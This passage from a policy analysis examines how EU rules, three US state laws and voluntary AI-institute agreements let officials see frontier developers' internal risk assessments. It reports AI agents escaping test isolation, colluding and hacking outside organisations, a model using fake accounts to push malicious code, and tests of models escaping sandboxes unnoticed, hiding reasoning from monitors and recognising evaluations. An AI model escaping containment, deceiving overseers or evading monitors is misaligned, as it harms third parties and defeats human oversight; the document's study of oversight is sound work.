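These powers depend on whether the Act applies to the model, and much of the Act's wording suggests that it applies only after release. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that the Act covers companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". That means making a model available there for the first time, whether or not anyone pays. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before release.

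Huxiu's Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that these provisions leave a gap because lawmakers had in mind finished models that companies sell, but a model can do damage during testing. If the developer never meant to release that version, the duties to evaluate it, secure it and report incidents may never have applied.

There is also a good textual case that these duties begin before release. The risks that developers must assess under Article 55 include those that may stem from a model's *development* (in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The word "development" would have little purpose if the duty began only at release. The Act's duty to notify can also arise before training has finished. According to the Act's preamble, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines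 treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. Signatories to the code have promised to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

A court can use the preamble to interpret the Act, but not to create a duty that the articles do not contain. The guidelines do not bind the court. The Commission's position is strongest for a model that later goes on the market, because the developer must then account for risks that arose before release. It is also fairly strong for a new version of a model that customers already use, and weakest for a model that never leaves the company.

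The research exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose. That definition does not seem to fit a model that escapes onto the public internet, even though the model is no longer confined to a laboratory.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers an unreleased model that engineers use to write the company's software. They may not be doing research on the model, but the company has not placed it on the market either. The preamble says that purely internal use does not normally count as placing on the market, but then says that models with systemic risk should always be covered. If the Commission asked for the risk team's memo about such a model, the developer could refuse, arguing that the Act did not apply, and the EU's courts might have to decide.

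### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office had held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers for a year before it could compel anyone. It called them its "first tool of choice" and said it would continue and, if anything, intensify them after August. Its staff is small. Before the powers took effect, it had 140 employees, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In 2014, the New York Fed alone had about half as many people for each of the largest banks.

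On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. According to Huxiu, more than 30 companies besides OpenAI, Anthropic and Google received requests, though the Commission did not publish a list.

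The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Elsewhere in EU law, including the new Article 75a, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be accurate. Article 91 has no separate category for simple requests, and the company must reply.

The Commission had reason to ask about security because, over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI notified the EU of its incident under the AI Act, according to a report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company can send such a notice as a precaution, without accepting that the Act applies.

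Both companies also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent the companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests to leading developers covered three topics. One was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In a speech five days later, she also mentioned external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. A bank supervisor would ask similar questions about a company's internal controls.

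The panel held a special meeting that day on the loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor models, and AI that helps improve itself, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. A formal alert from the panel would give the AI Office a clear basis for evaluating a model under Article 92.

By December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that these could open that month or in January. The Commission wanted more detail on the break-ins and whether they had affected any organisation in the EU. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act covered this, since both incidents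 happened during testing. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

The Commission can request information and test models before it opens proceedings, so opening them would not in itself give officials any new right to documents. It would start the process that can end in a fine, and a company that contested the fine could ask the Court of Justice to decide how far the research exemption extends.

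## What must developers report to US states?

Large AI developers must regularly send California a summary of their conclusions about the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will require the same. None of the three laws lets officials read the underlying assessment, question the people who wrote it or inspect the company. But all three expressly cover models that a developer uses and has not released, whereas the EU left open whether its rules cover them.

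### California's quarterly summary

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It deals with catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arise in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it escapes the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

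Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, whose corporate groups had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". When the company releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It doesn't have to publish them for a model it never releases, even if outside evaluators test that model.

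The company must separately send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, a confidential summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using its frontier models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies in writing. The company does not need the office's agreement to set that schedule.

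The legislature did not specify what the summary must contain, so a company need not name the model, describe the tests or mention that its staff disagreed. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page that leads companies to the filing portal, quotes the statute and adds no instructions.

The law also does not define "internal use". Engineers who write software with an unreleased model are plainly using it, but a company could argue that testing a model is not use. SB 53 requires a company to summarise "any" assessment it makes, but does not fix how many it must make, or when. The company's own framework may set the number and timing, and the state can penalise a company that breaks its framework. A company with a demanding framework will therefore probably have to report more to the state than a company with a vague one.

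Cal OES has no right to see the assessment behind the summary. The Act requires the office to review incident reports, but not the summaries. It may read the summaries, but must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know.

Only the Attorney General can sue a company over a bad summary, but companies do not send him the summaries. SB 53 allows Cal OES to pass incident reports and employees' disclosures to other parts of government, but that provision does not cover the summaries. Cal OES might still be able to show them to the Attorney General on the ground that he needs to know, but this is debatable.

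The public learns even less. From January 2027 Cal OES must report every year to the legislature and the governor, but only on incidents, and only in anonymised and aggregated form. The legislature exempted the summaries from public records requests because they might contain information that could threaten public safety. That is a fair reason to withhold an account of how a model could do harm, but the law does not require Cal OES to publish even the number of summaries it has received.

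The risk team's memo concerns a model that engineers have been using for six weeks. If the company treats the memo as an assessment of catastrophic risk, it has to summarise it in its next filing, perhaps three months later. The company might write that staff had "identified improvements" to the safeguards on one model. An official would have nothing to check that phrase against. The main protection is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which covers both confidential and public filings. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and somebody would have to discover that the phrase was misleading before the ban could be enforced.

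This is step 2 of the five-step scale, but weaker than the EU's Model Report, because a Californian summary can leave out the company's reasoning and test results. Companies below the revenue threshold don't have to submit a summary. This would exempt a well-funded laboratory that trained a frontier model but sold almost nothing, even though nearly all its use of the model would be internal.

SB 1047, a broader California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given state officials more access. It required annual outside audits and allowed the Attorney General to read the unredacted reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, describes that later law as trusting companies to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, while empowering public bodies to verify their claims. But the law provides very little means of verifying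 claims about companies' internal use of their models. The report urges California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers, Michael Chen, has since joined Cal OES, and two other contributors have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI, so the state evidently has to compete with the companies for people who understand the subject.

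### A hack that the law did not cover

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, large or small, to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Act recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
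- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only a case of deception can count before the model has harmed anyone.

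In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, recounts that the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a way to communicate, then worked together to get internet access and hack Hugging Face, another AI company.

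SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake. The law's deception clause comes closest to covering it. The state could have argued that the agents deceived OpenAI when they escaped their isolation, and that a test of hacking is not a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI could have answered that exploiting a gap in a test environment is not deception. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

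State officials therefore had to request information themselves. Fifteen states demanded it from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its model security (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). SB 53 creates no subpoena power, so he presumably relied on his office's general authority to investigate. In November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026).

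A subpoena can be used to obtain papers that would never appear in a summary, such as any assessment OpenAI wrote before the test. But Bonta could use a subpoena only after the agents had broken into another company. A supervisor with a standing right to documents might have read the same assessment while OpenAI was still planning the test.

Outsiders have found it easier to challenge what companies publish. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and thereby violated SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told *Fortune* it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026). In September the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with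 latest model releases*. In both cases critics could compare what OpenAI had publicly promised with what it had visibly done. Nobody outside the state government and the companies can do that with the confidential summaries.

### New York's office inside the bank regulator

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an earlier version in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She and the legislature then agreed to align it with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The version the legislature first passed would have let state officials ask to see a company's safety protocol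 with redactions only where federal law required them, but the final Act does not give them this right.

The summary is the same as California's, and again the law does not specify what it must contain or expressly require officials to review it. But companies will send it to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers.

This office has more control than Cal OES. A company needs the office's agreement to report on any schedule other than every three months. The office may pass summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. Narayan proposes that the office share safety reports with other states over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Companies must report an incident to the office within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred, whereas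 California allows 15 days.

The department will also divide the cost of administering the Act among large developers. To develop or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a statement that names its main owners and the people who will take officials' inquiries. The Act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A model that engineers use only in San Francisco would not be covered, but it probably would be once colleagues in a New York office began to use it.

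A drafting error in the Act could leave reports on internal use open to public records requests. The Act exempts these reports if companies make them under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature evidently intended, and New York's records law separately protects trade secrets.

**Can bank examiners inspect an AI developer?** The RAISE Act does not allow the Department of Financial Services to send its bank examiners to OpenAI. The department's examination power comes from the state's Banking Law and covers the institutions named there, such as banks, trust companies and licensed lenders. The RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law and does not extend that power to AI developers. The law firm Alston & Bird writes that the department has gained direct regulatory authority over large AI developers, including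 those outside finance. That authority covers registration, reporting and rules, but an examination also requires a power to compel documents and testimony. The Act does not expressly require a company to answer inquiries sent to its named contact.

The department may still be able to investigate a suspected breach. The Financial Services Law gives the department's superintendent subpoena powers in investigations, and the RAISE Act leaves existing legal rights and remedies intact. A developer could object that those powers are meant for financial products. Even if the department won that argument, it could use the powers only when it had something to investigate.

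Section 1429 lets the office make rules to implement the Act and "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. On a generous reading, the office could require companies to attach the full assessment to each summary, which would come close to step 3. It would struggle to justify a rule allowing officials to interview staff or enter premises, because neither is a form of reporting. The Act sets no deadline for making any rules.

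The office, known as DIGIT, is still very small. On 21 September 2026 Hochul announced its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). He is a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at an AI security company. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later state Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the Act, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

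### Illinois and its private auditors

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later. Developers must also send internal-use summaries to the state's emergency management agency. The Act sets no later date for these, so this duty appears to start in 2027.

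The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that California and New York have no equivalent of the annual audit. Each large developer must hire an independent third party with experience of frontier model safety to check whether the developer has complied with the Act's main section. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

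The auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The auditor checks compliance with a section that also contains the duty to send summaries and the ban on misleading statements. A thorough auditor would therefore have to read the internal risk assessments and compare them with the summaries. No official in any of the three states has a right to do this.

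The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have enough authority. This would be hard to do without some board papers or committee records, though the Act mentions neither. The company can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The Act gives the auditor a right of access to "materials" but does not mention interviews, so the auditor might have no right to ask the author of a vague memo what it meant.

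The state will receive little of this. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the agency and the Attorney General. If they ask to see the report, the company can still redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. No clause entitles officials to unredacted reports or auditors' working papers, although the Act exempts both from public records requests if officials obtain them. US bank examiners, by contrast, expect routine access to internal auditors' working papers.

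| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient of summaries | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency |
| Trigger | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Same | Same |
| Required content | A summary, with no list of contents | Same | Same |
| Frequency | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company specifies | Every three months, or another schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or another schedule, apparently with the agency's agreement |
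| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Confidentiality of summaries | Exempt from records requests, with no express power to share them | Exempt, but the office may share them within government | Exempt, with no express power to share them |
| Inspection power | None in the Act | None in the Act | None for officials, but a private auditor sees the materials needed |
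| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

These penalties are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual sales for a company just over the revenue threshold, compared with a maximum of 3% in the EU. A large developer has more to fear from the publicity of a lawsuit than from the fine.

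### Whistleblowers

An employee can tell officials what a summary left out. In California, risk staff can report concerns internally, and those reports must reach the directors each quarter. Staff can also take the same kinds of concern to the Attorney General, who has a hotline, or to a federal authority. SB 53 protects them if they have reasonable cause for the concern.

The company may not punish these employees or use a contract to silence them. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

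The list of officials these employees may approach does not include Cal OES. An employee who had seen both an assessment and a misleading summary of it would therefore be safer telling the Attorney General than Cal OES, which received the summary. California's general whistleblower law partly fills this gap by protecting any employee who reports a violation of law to a government agency. It is less useful to an engineer outside the risk team who sees a serious danger that breaks no law.

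Illinois lets the same kind of employee report to either the emergency management agency or the Attorney General, and has amended its general whistleblower law to protect any worker who discloses a violation of the Act in good faith. But its legislators made a drafting error: they exempted employees' reports under section 30 from public records requests, although the whistleblower provisions are in section 20. An employee might reasonably worry that a report naming colleagues could become public.

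The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. New York's general labour law protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and in September 2026 James's office publicised a portal for technology workers who have information about dangerous AI development, Spangler reports.

Whistleblowers could help officials in these states more than they could help bank supervisors, who can demand a document whenever they like. A state official first has to learn that a particular assessment exists and suspect that something is wrong with it. An employee can tell the official about both, and the Attorney General could then demand the document in an investigation. But this depends on someone being willing to risk their career. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual, anonymised report on these disclosures, which may show how many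 people are willing to take that risk.

### Could federal law override the states?

Federal law can displace state law (pre-emption), but this usually requires an act of Congress or a rule from an agency that Congress has empowered. Congress rejected a first proposal to ban state regulation of AI. In November 2025 a coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposed another proposal, which its supporters wanted to add to the annual defence bill (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025).

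In December 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and created a task force to challenge conflicting state laws in court. The order does not itself override any state's law, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, which advised companies to assume that the Californian and New York requirements were still fully in force. The Federal Communications Commission also opened an inquiry into pre-empting state AI laws. California Attorney General Bonta opposed the inquiry (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*).

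The White House and the states were no closer to agreement by the autumn of 2026. A White House official told Spangler that a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation, while Hochul called Trump's approach an abdication of responsibility. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Pritzker, on signing the Illinois law, argued that Congress and the president ought to pass something similar but were unwilling to. Duball reports that the companies were beginning to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had laid out. The states carried on with their own laws, and New York was registering developers in November.

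These three laws use nearly identical definitions, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers them a de facto national standard, so the complaint about a patchwork applies less to them than to state AI regulation in general. A developer could probably send the same summary to all three states.

The state laws also allow federal rules to replace their own in some cases. Officials in California and New York can designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's, and companies can then follow that one instead. This covers only incident reports, so companies would still have to submit the summaries. Illinois would let a federal standard replace its whole Act, but only if that standard required equivalent audits. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress expressly pre-empted the state laws without providing a replacement, developers would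 no longer have to tell these states anything about the risks of models they use only internally.

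## What do government AI institutes receive under voluntary agreements?

Government AI institutes receive models, often before release and sometimes with the safeguards removed, along with any technical documents the developer chooses to share. Their published reports describe tests of models, not board papers or interviews with risk staff. No law entitles the institutes to models or documents, so developers can stop sharing them. In September 2026, the UK's institute did not receive new American models, reportedly at the White House's request.

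### The agreements

The British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. It is a research organisation inside the science ministry and has no regulatory powers. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Both began as "safety" institutes and changed their names in 2025.

| Institute | Developer | Date | What is public |
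|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Anthropic, OpenAI | August 2024 | An announcement that the institute would get major new models before and after release |
| CAISI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | First half of 2026 | The purpose, which is testing before public release |
| AISI | Anthropic | February 2025 | A memorandum on public services and AI, including work with AISI on security risks |
| AISI | OpenAI | July 2025 | A memorandum that includes sharing technical information with AISI |
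| AISI | Google DeepMind | December 2025 | A research partnership that includes access to models and data |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report, lists the five developers that have agreements with CAISI. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the tests focus on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Neither government has published the detailed terms of testing, such as how early a developer should hand over a model.

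The British memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI are expressly not legally binding, and neither institute can fine a company for withholding a model. Banks are legally required to admit their examiners, but a developer that refuses AISI access is at most breaking a voluntary commitment.

The institutes are also not entirely free to publish what they find. AISI publishes selected results and withholds commercially sensitive or security-related details. When it released its first results in May 2024, it replaced the models' names with colours. In December 2026 it still identified one recent model only by the codename DERWENT and did not disclose the developer. Developers also summarise the institutes' findings in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models, and they control the wording of those summaries.

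### What the institutes have received

In autumn 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and then OpenAI's o1. They measured how well each model could help with biology, hacking and software development, and also tried to defeat Claude's safeguards. Both reports described the testing period as limited but didn't give its length.

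Developers shared more in 2025, when they wanted the institutes to attack their safeguards. In September, Anthropic wrote that it had given them early versions of its classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests), models without that protection, design details and a list of known weaknesses. OpenAI said it gave AISI similar prototypes, models that do not refuse requests, internal policy text and the reasoning of a program that monitored for biological misuse. CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them.

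Some of these were internal papers that the public would never have seen. But the companies chose them to help testers break a particular safeguard, so they would not necessarily show whether staff thought the whole model was too dangerous to use.

In July 2026 AISI tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The version tested lacked the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and, as was then its standard practice, left the model connected to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In one, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's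 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

AISI may not have seen all of the model's reasoning. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes a passage in which a second AI, assigned to summarise that reasoning, refused because the content was too deceptive. AISI apparently received a summary for at least that part of the run, and an investigator would have learned more from the original text.

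Because AISI had the model, it could investigate for itself, and it recreated the test in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often.

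Anthropic published its own investigation the same day. XenoSpectrum reports that the company and AISI disagreed about why newer models behaved better in such tests. The reason may have been better training or a better ability to recognise a test. An institute that has only the model can vary the test but cannot inspect how the company changed the training.

The table sets out what the public record shows for particular models.

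| Model or safeguards | Institute | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) and o1, 2024 | Both | Versions from before release, for a limited period |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | AISI | The model, but only after its first public release |
| Claude safeguards, 2025 | Both | Prototypes, unprotected models, design details, known weaknesses |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 safeguards, 2025 | AISI | Prototypes, models that do not refuse, policy text, a monitor's reasoning |
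| Claude Mythos 5, July 2026 | AISI | A version without cyber safeguards, with at least some reasoning summarised |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AISI | Nothing before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, September 2026 | AISI | Reportedly nothing before release |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, late 2026 | AISI | A version from before release, without safeguards |

### Testing Claude Mythos 5.2

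AISI's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 show what an institute can learn from a model alone. Developers often have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes as it plans, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. This monitoring matters a great deal for internal deployment, and AISI wanted to know how easily a model could evade it.

The researchers placed models in simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, and had them try to escape. A monitor could read the models' actions but not their reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that in the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with 32% for DERWENT and less than 15% for earlier models.

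That figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. If those runs are included, the share in which it escaped unnoticed falls to roughly 16%. The monitor also caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. The experiment therefore measured an ability under favourable conditions, and provides little evidence of how often the model would try to escape without being asked.

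AISI also tested whether a model's written reasoning contains what a monitor needs. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. The more a model can work out without writing, the less there is for a monitor to read. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

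The institute concluded that monitors were still useful but that the trend showed no sign of reversing by itself. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the findings, adds that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor weakened faster than expected.

AISI tested whether models could hide parts of their reasoning when told to, but acknowledged that it had no figures on how common this was in ordinary use. It also found that in 96% of cases in one alignment evaluation, Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested. Good behaviour in such an evaluation is weak evidence of how the model will behave when it believes its work is real.

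A simulated sandbox also cannot show whether Anthropic's monitors would catch the model inside the company. An official would need access to Anthropic's records and staff to find that out.

### Papers that do not appear in the record

None of the accounts above mentions an institute receiving a complete internal risk assessment, a board paper or figures on how much a company uses its own models. They also don't mention formal interviews with risk staff. The safeguard documents of 2025 came closest, sometimes reaching step 2 or 3 of the five-step scale.

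The institutes may receive more in private. The detailed terms of their agreements are unpublished, their staff have to talk to company engineers to run tests, and OpenAI's memorandum with the UK provides for sharing technical information. But an institute would read a company's internal papers only if the company offered them.

If AISI tested the model that the risk team had warned about in its memo, it might find the same weakness in the safeguards and report it to the company. But the test would not reveal that staff had already raised the problem, or that management had let engineers keep using the model for six weeks. The test might also come too late. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that risks are now emerging earlier, during development.

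### The White House order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, this led the White House to consider reviewing the most capable models before release, which the Trump administration had not done previously.

President Trump signed the resulting order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up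 to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose.

An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group (2026). The signed order also added the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, to the list of agencies to consult, but it did not put CAISI in charge.

The order provides for access to models and does not mention risk assessments, company records or staff. Its 30-day period counts back from the planned release to partners, so a developer could use a model internally for months before the period began. The framework might not cover a model that the company never meant to release. The order also expressly rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence.

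The government soon began restricting models anyway. On 12 June it used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Anthropic's Fable model, CSIS reports. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the action against Fable did not rest on any formal testing process and was apparently prompted by a report from Amazon of a way around the model's safeguards. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted (Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)).

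An official said in early August that the voluntary framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September a coalition from the left and right asked for it to be published. Developers of open-source models had largely been left out of the preview, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The text was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it barred developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

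Critics soon disputed the word "voluntary". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto system of preapproval, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* made the same argument from the political left. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the president could not lawfully impose licensing without authority from Congress. Both points can be true, because the order itself did not compel anyone, and the pressure on companies came from export controls and private requests.

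The US government has therefore been able to hold back a model without any standing right to read the developer's staff assessments of it, whereas bank supervisors normally read a bank's internal papers before they act.

### Late access and refusals

From the start, AISI had trouble getting access to models. In April 2024, five months after leading developers agreed at a British summit to let governments test their models, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything like pre-release access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out.

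Google DeepMind confirmed to *Time* in 2025 that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing the model to the public that March. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its safety commitments. The company replied that it was honouring its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by AISI.

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) and *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) both reported that this was the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. Anthropic's announcement said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to expand access.

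The reason became clearer later that month, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until US agencies had tested them (summarised by Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. An American official said that the developers were "American companies" and that the White House wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. The request appeared to cover Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September (Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

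The White House had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI then received Mythos 5.2 before its release, so the gap in access was short. But several models had reached customers in the meantime, and the institute could do nothing about it. American officials had been able to cut off Britain's testers without changing a law or persuading the British government to agree.

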